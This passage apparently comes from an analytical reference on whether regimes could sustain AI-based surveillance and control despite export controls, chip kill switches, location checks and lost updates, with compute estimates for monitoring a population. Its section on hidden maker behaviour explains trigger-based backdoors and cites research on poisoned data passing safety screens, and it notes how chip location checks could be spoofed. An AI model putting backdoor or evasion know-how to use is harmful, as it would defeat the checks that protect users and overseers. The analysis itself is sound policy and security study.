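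The bureau filed the rule on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which cites the rule's provisions. News reports gave other effective dates. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) said on 16 November that the rule applied immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a date 90 days away. The 90-day period is for data centres already serving restricted companies, which have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

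An owner that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". Washington can only threaten the owner's future supply of chips and hope that the owner ends the tenant's contract. It cannot log in to a Malaysian company's computers and shut out a tenant, as Anthropic could with its users. An owner that plans to expand would probably comply, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less to fear, at least until they wear out.

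The rule would affect a regime's companies only if the regime's country was on the list. Washington could add a country but might have reasons not to. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on one data-centre company to avoid upsetting relations with China.

### Keeping a copy

A regime can avoid most of this by running a model on its own machines. A model is a file or a set of files. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and fit on a single large hard drive. The developer has no connection to a copy on the regime's disks. If the developer changes the licence, deletes the original or goes bankrupt, the copy will run as before, as long as the regime has the chips for it.

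Governments have failed to contain software before. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source programs. By 2000 the US government had dropped most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same difficulty with open-weight models. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that buyers like them because no country can suddenly ban their use, and that the June shutdown made this advantage more obvious.

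The closed models that a regime gives up are still better, but their lead is shrinking. RUSI notes that people commonly put the gap at some months, though it considers the evidence for that figure contested. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but cannot yet match Mythos 5.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured part of the gap in July 2026 by testing Kimi K3's hacking ability. In one test, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In another test, models had to break into a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3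 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would have found those models less useful for hacking than the scores suggest. Hacking is also one of the harder things a regime might want from AI. Matching faces, transcribing calls and sorting reports are much easier, and a model some months behind the best could probably do them about as well. If so, a regime that loses access to closed models would lose little of its everyday control and more of its ability to fight a capable enemy.

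This escape depends on someone continuing to publish good models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future releases, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A regime would keep the models it had already downloaded but get nothing newer. Training a replacement would be hard because, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, the cost of leading models grows two to three and a half times a year.

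A regime might instead try to obtain a closed model's weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the most advanced closed weights under export control, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed that classification. Developers still have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so a regime would probably have to steal them or persuade a developer to install the model on the regime's premises.

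States have also prepared for a cut-off of satellite navigation, as Germany once did with wireless. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service after that. Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, at great expense, even though Europe had been an American ally for decades. Downloading a model in case a hosted one is withdrawn costs almost nothing by comparison.

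### Running without updates

Given the same footage and settings, a copied model will work the same in five years as it does today. A regime without updates can still suffer an absolute loss, where its system does less than it did on the day of the cut-off. It can also suffer a relative loss, where the system works as well as ever but the regime's opponents get better.

Most absolute losses in a model's performance come from changes in the world around it. A police model will misread a type of vehicle or a slang word that appeared after it was trained. The regime can repair some of this itself by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Updating a face recognition system is easier still, because it compares each image with a database, and officials can add a newly wanted person without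 changing the model.

Repairs cause more trouble. An accelerator needs a driver (the program through which the operating system controls it) and firmware (the software inside the device). Machines whose driver, firmware and model already work together will continue to run. But if an accelerator fails and the regime can replace it only with a newer type, the replacement may need a newer driver, which may need a newer operating system, and each change can break something else. Some commercial software also checks its licence periodically and stops or slows down if the check fails. A careful regime would use open-source software where it could and keep spare accelerators of the types it already had.

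A supplier state could make security fixes slow and uncertain to arrive, but it probably couldn't stop them. Linux, the operating system on most servers, is open source, and anyone can download its fixes. Firmware for accelerators and network switches comes only from the manufacturer, but a customer in another country can pass it on, and a file is far easier to smuggle than a rack of servers.

Every fix that a regime misses is dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the flaw that was fixed and attack anyone still running the old version. AI has made such attacks cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack on a company network. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 for a full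 attempt. Most real attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and a regime cut off from updates would accumulate unpatched systems.

The regime could use its own model in defence. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a critical one in the widely used SQLite database, and programmers fixed it before attackers could exploit it. An open-weight model could do some of this work, and the regime's engineers could write their own fixes for open-source programs. They would struggle to fix the manufacturers' firmware because they do not have its source code. The regime could also disconnect its data centre from the internet, but automated rule needs cameras and drones all over the country, and each connection to them gives attackers a possible way in.

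How much a relative loss matters depends on the opponent. A foreign army or intelligence service with the latest models could probably break into a system that had gone three years without fixes. Unarmed protesters are much weaker, but they too can download new models. If they know which open-weight model the police use, they can run the same one at home and look for clothing, face paint or wording that fools it. A developer that learned of such a trick would normally fix the weakness in the next version, but a regime stuck with the old version would have to discover the trick itself and train its copy to resist it.

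Losing updates may therefore do little harm to a regime whose only opponents are its own disarmed citizens, but much more to one that also faces a capable foreign enemy. Missing updates will not bring down a regime's systems on their own, so a supplier state that wants to weaken the regime by withholding them may also need to attack those systems or help someone else do so.

### Behaviour hidden by the maker

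A regime that copies a foreign model also has to trust whoever trained it. A developer could plant what researchers call a backdoor by adding training examples that always pair a rare signal, such as a particular symbol or phrase, with a particular response. The model would then behave normally in every test that lacks the signal. Inspecting the model is not a dependable check either, because it consists of billions or trillions of numbers instead of readable lines of code, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will behave.

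Disconnecting the model from the internet would not remove a backdoor. The signal that triggers it could still reach the model through the regime's own cameras. For example, someone in a crowd might hold up a sign that causes the model directing the drones to order them to land.

Research from late 2026 makes this harder to dismiss. In October researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. They had an AI model write such data for a small research model and practise against the screen. With enough attempts it succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. In November Clarke and colleagues found in small models that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A buyer could not rely on checking a sample of the training data, or on harmless data diluting the harmful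 data. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their full training data anyway.

These were laboratory experiments, and they do not show that any government has sabotaged a model for export. A maker would have to plant the backdoor before it knew who would use the model, so hospitals and friendly governments that downloaded the model would get the backdoor too. If anyone found it, customers would stop trusting the maker's other models. A backdoor is also better suited to weakening a regime once, by surprise, than to putting pressure on its ruler, who could change models after learning of it.

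The regime could protect itself by running models from rival countries side by side and letting the drones act only when the models agreed. An American developer and a Chinese one are unlikely to have planted the same signal. This would take more chips, and a single backdoor could still stop the drones by making one model disagree. It also wouldn't help much against poisoned text that a third party had put on public websites, because both developers might have trained on the same pages.

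## Chips and machines that can be disabled from abroad

A regime that runs a copied model on its own machines still depends on chips that a foreign company designed. If that company or its home government could disable the chips remotely, owning them would be little safer than renting them.

People use the term "kill switch" for at least three things. A *remote command* is a signal that stops a device, and a regime can block it by keeping the device off outside networks. A *lapsing licence* is a permission that must be renewed regularly for the device to keep working, so disconnecting the device ensures that the permission runs out. *Support dependence* means that the device keeps running but slowly becomes useless without the maker's software, data or technicians.

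### How a chip licence would work

Nobody sells an AI chip that needs a renewable licence from a government, but engineers have worked out how one might operate.

1. The maker builds a small secure processor into the chip and fixes a public key in its permanent memory. This key can check a digital signature but cannot create one. The licensing body keeps the private key, which can.
2. When the chip needs a new licence, the secure processor generates a random number and sends it out with the chip's identity.
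3. If the licensing body still approves of the owner, it signs a message containing that number and an allowance, such as 30 days of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.
5. A counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several designs. One, by Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it can permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in. The enclosure is easier to protect than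 thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker only has to get past it to defeat the whole system.

A scheme described by the research organisation RAND would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. A regime with 10,000 such chips would then have the computing power of 100.

Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the licensing body stopped renewing, half the licences would expire within 15 days and the rest within 30. A ban on new sales would take years to have the same effect. Stockpiling would also help the regime less than it would against a sales ban. If every spare chip had an unused 30-day licence, a regime with as many spare chips as it had in use could keep computing at full capacity for only one more month.

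### Locating a chip by signal delay

A licensing body might also want to know where a chip is before renewing its licence. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, can send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The reply has to make a round trip, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

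If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and cables rarely run straight, so the true maximum distance is usually shorter.

A delayed reply can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. A timing uncertainty of 0.2 milliseconds adds 30 kilometres of uncertainty in distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a similar figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which puts the best accuracy at about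 20 miles (32 kilometres). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

The method also shows only where the replying device is, so someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in another device near the landmark. Ansari considers large-scale deception a theoretical concern, while Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

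If a regime bought its chips legally, a location check would show them where they should be. The supplier state would learn roughly how many chips the regime had. To stop them from working, it would also need a licence requirement built into the chips, or a lock that disables any chip whose location it cannot verify.

### From working tools to proposals

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows those that matter most here.

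| Mechanism | State in 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | in force | deployable now |
| Inspection of data centres | no technical obstacle | deployable now |
| Location by signal delay, in software | some checks in use | near-term |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | proposed | needs research and development |
| Off-switch or renewable licence in the chip | detailed designs, no working prototype | needs research and development |
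| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | concept | speculative |

Chips already on sale have some of the features a licence would need. The H100 has secret keys fused in at manufacture, starts only with signed firmware and can prove its identity to another computer. It also has counters that track its calculations, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and the owner can access them through firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. Even if work began now, that would not happen until between 2032 and 2034.

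Location checks are much further along. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Nvidia hoped in 2025 to sell several hundred thousand chips of one model to China alone.

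Fleet Intelligence estimates location from signal delay and self-reported server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool also cannot show who is renting a chip. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to a cloud company that refuses.

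The US Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be location software or a periodic inspection. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

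An earlier Senate text set a 180-day deadline, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The text also required a study of further measures, including tamper protection and checks on what a chip is computing, which the department could later make compulsory. These provisions are meant for finding diverted chips, not shutting them down, though tamper-resistant hardware would make it easier to add an off-switch later.

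On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills that his colleagues want in the annual defence bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the group included the Chip Security Act and that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach it to the defence bill. The act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

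The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, but two weeks later it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

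### Nvidia's case and China's suspicion

Nvidia accepts tracking that the customer knows about but rejects off-switches. Its 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says Nvidia chips have none of these and never should. The chips run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models, and the post says a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

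The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and the government's access put customers off. The comparison is fair with regard to trust but fits less well technically, because Clipper had to preserve a way to read secrets, whereas a licence only has to control whether a chip keeps working.

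Nvidia also has a commercial reason to argue this way. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export limits. Washington had allowed sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" and cited unnamed American experts as saying that the company had mature technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely. Nvidia denied that anyone could use its chips this way.

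The regulator published no evidence of a kill switch in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, so a bill that had not passed was already hurting sales. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers, so fear of a kill switch may not have been the main reason for that advice.

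### Tractors, terminals, fighters and chipmaking machines

Companies have disabled other kinds of machine in wartime. In spring 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that they moved some of it more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya. The dealer could track the machines by GPS, and when the thieves tried to start the harvesters, someone had already locked them remotely. The removals had taken weeks, which left plenty of time to send the lock command.

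The lock made the theft much less profitable, but the thieves still had the machines. A source told CNN that the thieves had found consultants to try to get round the lock, and that they could make money by selling the parts. American farmers had been using unofficial software to get round Deere's restrictions for years. A state that depended on locked machines would have more skilled people working to unlock them, and a stronger reason to succeed, than the thieves or the farmers had.

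Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, has had far more effect on the war. A Starlink terminal is useless unless the satellites accept its signal, so SpaceX can refuse service by area, speed or individual terminal. Ukraine's army was relying on it within weeks of the 2022 invasion. That September Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022, and that the cut left troops without communications and contributed to a failed encirclement. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

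Russian forces obtained terminals too, through intermediaries, because SpaceX does not sell them in Russia. By early 2026 they were mounting the terminals on attack drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help in late January, and within days the company began blocking terminals that moved at drone speeds. In early February Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals, and any terminal not on the list stopped working in Ukraine.

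Russian units lost connections they had used to direct drones and artillery, and Ukrainian troops counter-attacked. An AFP analysis of battlefield maps found that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days in mid-February, its fastest advance in more than two years. The shutdown was probably not the only cause, since Moscow was also restricting Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers used. But the Russian army fought worse almost as soon as it lost the foreign service, and no other case comes closer to the position of a regime whose machines depend on a supplier abroad.

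Deciding to block the terminals took much longer than blocking them. Ukrainian intelligence had reported Russian use of Starlink two years earlier. SpaceX could not safely block every unknown terminal until Ukraine had told it which were its own. Some Ukrainian users who had not registered also lost service. Approving terminals one by one still gave SpaceX more precise control than Anthropic had over its users in June 2026. Russia fell back on radio links and cables, and Ukrainian officials warned that it was trying to get Ukrainians to register terminals on its behalf.

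In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and European politicians asked whether it could also ground their F-35s, the American fighters that many European air forces fly. The Pentagon replied that the F-35 had no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said that it was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has remotely disabled an F-35 in this dispute.

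Buyers can be exposed even if both statements are true. The F-35 relies on American software updates, a maintenance network and mission data files, which help it recognise enemy radars. Without new files it could still take off, but over time it would become easier to shoot down, and a lack of spare parts would ground more and more aircraft. In February 2026 a Dutch defence official, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that Europeans could "jailbreak" the aircraft's software as people do with an iPhone. That might work for the software, but it would not supply engine parts. The suspicion alone lost the United States some goodwill. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when he cast doubt on buying the aircraft, and Canada reviewed its order.

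The chipmaking machines in Taiwan may have a remote off switch. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV lithography machines there, which cost around €200 million each, if China invaded, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this. The report relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has tested the switch in a crisis, so it is unknown how quickly it would work or how long the machines would stay disabled. The switch is meant to stop an invader from gaining working fabs, which is easier than bringing down a regime that has had years to prepare.

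These machines also need constant servicing by specialists. The MATCH Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China, according to Faisal. Negotiators had softened an earlier version that banned such servicing outright. Withholding service can disable a machine more slowly than a remote command would, but it doesn't depend on a switch that someone could hack.

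### Old chips, wary buyers and stolen keys

Most AI chips already in use have no off-switch, and a supplier state cannot add one remotely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats adding location checks through a firmware upgrade as a manageable technical problem. That may be true when the chips' owners want to cooperate, but a regime that expected a conflict with the supplier would refuse the upgrade.

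Supplier states could still require the feature in every chip they sell after a certain date. Their control would then grow as the regime expanded or replaced old machines, but not in proportion to the number of locked chips. In a hypothetical case, a regime needs 8,000 chips to stay in charge. It owns 10,000 old ones without locks and buys 10,000 new ones with locks. Letting the licences lapse would halve its computing power but leave it in charge. The lapse would threaten its rule only once failures had reduced the unlocked chips below 8,000. A regime could therefore keep its old chips for policing and use the new ones for work it could do without.

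Buyers might also avoid locked chips. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that such controls would push other countries to build their own industries, as American export controls have pushed China. She adds that other governments could not verify whether the United States was keeping unmonitored chips or secret access for itself. The H20 affair supports her point about distrust. But Huawei's output is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, so most buyers who refuse American chips cannot yet find enough alternatives.

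Customers who badly want chips may accept conditions to get them. Asked about Fleet Intelligence, an executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. But tracking is a much milder condition than an off-switch, and an honest cloud company has less to fear from either than a ruler whose police depend on the chips. A rich importer could insist on unlocked chips while still on good terms with its supplier, and the supplier might agree to win the sale.

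The danger from attackers depends on the design. If chips can be disabled by remote command, anyone who stole the means of sending it could shut down hospitals and banks along with the regime's data centre. If chips need a current licence to run, someone who stole the private key could issue licences to keep the regime's chips running, but could not stop anyone else's. The worse risk with licences is that the licensing service fails or is attacked, because every customer's chips would then stop working as their licences expired. Longer licences would allow more time for repairs, but would also give a regime more time to prepare for a cutoff. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even location checks would create weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies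 that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so adding location requires little change.

A regime could also tamper with its chips in its own laboratories for years, with no one to stop it. Ansari argues that governance hardware only has to be hard to break without leaving traces, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. That standard suits a treaty whose members want to appear honest. A regime that had already expelled the inspectors would not care about leaving traces, so a licence meant to restrain it would have to withstand the tampering, which is the harder engineering problem and the one with no working prototype.

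## How much computing power automated rule needs

The chips a regime already owns protect it only as far as they exceed its sufficiency threshold, the smallest amount of working hardware with which it can keep control. A regime that owns 10,000 accelerators can lose a fifth of them if its threshold is 8,000, and almost two-thirds if its threshold is 3,500. Any estimate of how long a regime could last without imports, how many spare chips it should buy or how much smuggling would save it depends on this threshold.

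Nobody has measured a sufficiency threshold, so any figure for one is an estimate. Drones, robots and cameras would each have a different threshold. The threshold for accelerators is the easiest to model, since engineers publish how fast these chips run particular AI models. It depends on peak demand rather than average demand, because enough computing power to watch a quiet capital may be too little when people riot in six cities at once.

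### Four kinds of work

The first job is watching and listening, which means turning images and sound into data such as a face, a number plate or a transcript. Small models can do this on modest chips. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* gives results for a small version of YOLO v11, a model that detects objects in pictures. An H100 processed 948 images a second, and an L40S, a less powerful data-centre card, processed 803. At five images a second from each camera, one L40S could cover about 160 cameras. Simple detection can also run on a chip inside the camera, which avoids sending all the video across the country.

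Analysing what the sensors collect takes much more computing power. The security technologist Schneier (2026) points out in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. An official, or another AI system, could ask who had met a certain man that month and what they complained about. This work needs a data centre, because the models are too large for a camera and have to combine records from many places.

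Showing every image to a large model would be wasteful. In Nvidia's results, the image-reading model Qwen3-VL processed about 18 product photographs a second on each GB300, a recent accelerator. At that rate, a million cameras sending one image a second would need about 55,000 of these chips. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates the cost of processing far less footage, a month of video from 100 cameras, and concludes that large-scale use of such models is out of reach for most organisations. A regime would probably use small models to sort the footage and pass only the unusual images to a large one.

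The work of directing machines can be divided in a similar way. A drone cannot wait for a distant data centre before swerving round a wall, so steering has to run on board. The data centre can assign patrols and plan how to surround a crowd. Nvidia lists a test in which DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025, must produce each new token (a word or part of a word) within 15 milliseconds. Each GB300 accelerator produced about 3,600 tokens a second under this limit, enough for roughly 54 streams of instructions. Giving 10,000 machines a stream each would take about 185 accelerators. A regime short of chips could leave more decisions to the machines' own software.

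Of all its computing work, a regime can most easily do without training new models, because it can copy an open-weight one. Training can also wait until the city is quiet. A regime that wanted its own model could settle for a weaker one. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model on H100 chips for $8 million to $14 million.

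### A worked estimate

In this reference's own hypothetical example, a regime rules 10 million people and has AI models process 50,000 tokens of text about each of them every day. That is about 37,000 English words, or four hours of speech, enough to cover most people's calls and messages and a log of their movements and purchases.

- 10 million people × 50,000 tokens = 5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day
- 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.8 million tokens a second
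- 5.8 million ÷ 5,000 tokens a second per accelerator ≈ 1,160 accelerators
- 1,160 × 3, to allow for peaks and faults ≈ 3,500 accelerators

The speed of 5,000 tokens a second is close to a published measurement. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* reports 5,145 tokens a second for each Nvidia B200 chip under heavy load, with about 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. Surveillance would have a similar ratio, because the system would read a great deal of material and write short reports.

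Other sources give different speeds. In the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia lists about 7,400 tokens a second per B200 for work with no deadline, and about 16,400 in a preview of its newest chip, Vera Rubin. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) assumes 3,000 a second for a small model on an H100, a figure kept low to avoid underestimating costs. The table changes one part of the example at a time and keeps the threefold allowance.

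| Change to the example | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 3,500 |
| B200 chips at MLPerf speed | 2,400 |
| Vera Rubin chips at MLPerf speed | 1,100 |
| Every answer under the 15-millisecond limit | 4,800 |
| H100 chips at the cautious planning speed | 5,800 |
| Close reading of one person in twenty | 170 |
| A population of 100 million | 35,000 |
| A long file on each person, reread daily | 12,000 |

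The last row uses a test from *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) by LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In the test, DeepSeek R1 read 128,000 tokens before writing each 8,000-token answer. Each GB300 chip wrote 226 tokens a second, enough to get through about 2,400 files a day. A regime that wanted its models to reconsider everyone's whole history every night would need a great many chips.

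The number of accelerators needed varies about seventyfold depending on whom the regime monitors and how closely, compared with about fivefold depending on the chip. Past police states were selective. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million and could not listen to every call. A regime that followed only likely organisers might manage with a few hundred accelerators, though it would be more likely to miss a protest that started among people it had ignored.

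Processing images and directing machines add little to the total. Passing 1,000 unusual images a second to a large model would take about 55 accelerators, and directing 10,000 machines would take about 185. The threefold allowance can cover both, so 3,500 accelerators is a reasonable working figure for this state.

The chips don't need to be new either. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that a newer chip read 3.8 times as fast as an H100 and wrote 4.8 times as fast. Those results imply that an H100 could read about 6,900 tokens a second or write about 2,800. With eight tokens read for each one written, it would process about 5,900 a second, slightly more than the example assumes. The test prompts were only 2,000 tokens long, and longer ones would slow the chip down.

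### A small fraction of a large cluster

Epoch AI compares data centres in H100-equivalents, a unit that its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by the peak speed of one H100 chip. A B200 is a little over twice as fast, so 3,500 of them come to about 8,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000, or about 185 times as many. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that even Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has about 81,000.

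The regime's accelerators would draw about 3.5 megawatts before cooling and could fit in one ordinary-looking building. Export controls strict enough to stop a country from training leading models could still leave it with more than enough chips to police its own people. The November 2026 American rule on remote access is stricter, because its licensing threshold is about a tenth of what this regime would need.

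### Better software on the same chips

The number of chips needed for a fixed task also falls as software improves. If algorithmic efficiency triples, a given ability takes a third of the computing power, so a model that needed 300 chips needs 100.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computing power needed for a given performance is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found it falling by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten for training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, after reviewing estimates from 1.1 to 300. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement to thin data, because developers often keep secret how much computing power a model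 used and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful.

These figures mostly concern training, but a regime with a copied model cares more about the cost of running it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025 and found that it fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better software, they looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers have little room for a markup, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement, in software efficiency, was about threefold a year.

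At that rate, the work that takes 3,500 accelerators today would take about 1,170 after a year and 130 after three. The regime's need would shrink much faster than its chips are likely to wear out. The computing needed for routine police work might fall more slowly, however. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

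A regime under a cut-off may not get all these gains. Some come with new open-weight models, which it could still download as long as developers kept publishing them. Others depend on the chip. LMSYS (2026) got up to eight times as many tokens from the same GB200 chips in under four months, partly by switching to a four-bit number format that these chips handle directly. The older H100 has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so a regime relying on it would miss much of that improvement. The gain also depends on how busy the chips are. In SemiAnalysis' test, a software update sped up a lightly loaded B200 by 79% but a heavily loaded one by only 16%.

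A regime that trained its own models would fall further behind. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress in training between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as computing power grows. In an example Epoch AI gives from that paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small experiment and 26 times as efficient in an experiment 30 times larger. The result for large models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, so it may not hold. Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. A regime without access to those models would find such data harder to make.

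### Opponents with better AI

The worked estimate assumes that the regime's task stays the same, because its 10 million subjects will not say many more words next year than they do now. Better software then reduces the computing power needed for that task. A regime that has to keep up with a rival faces a growing task, because the rival's improvements raise the standard it has to meet.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though any given level of performance became cheaper. Developers keep building larger models and letting them reason for longer. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued for three and a half years, the largest data centre would have about 12,000 times as much computing power as the regime in the example,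 up from 185 times today.

Reserves provide little protection against a rising need. Suppose the regime owns 10,500 accelerators, three times the 3,500 it needs now, and the number it needs triples each year. After 12 months it would have none to spare, even if no chips had failed. If the need stayed fixed, the same reserve would last until two-thirds of the chips had failed.

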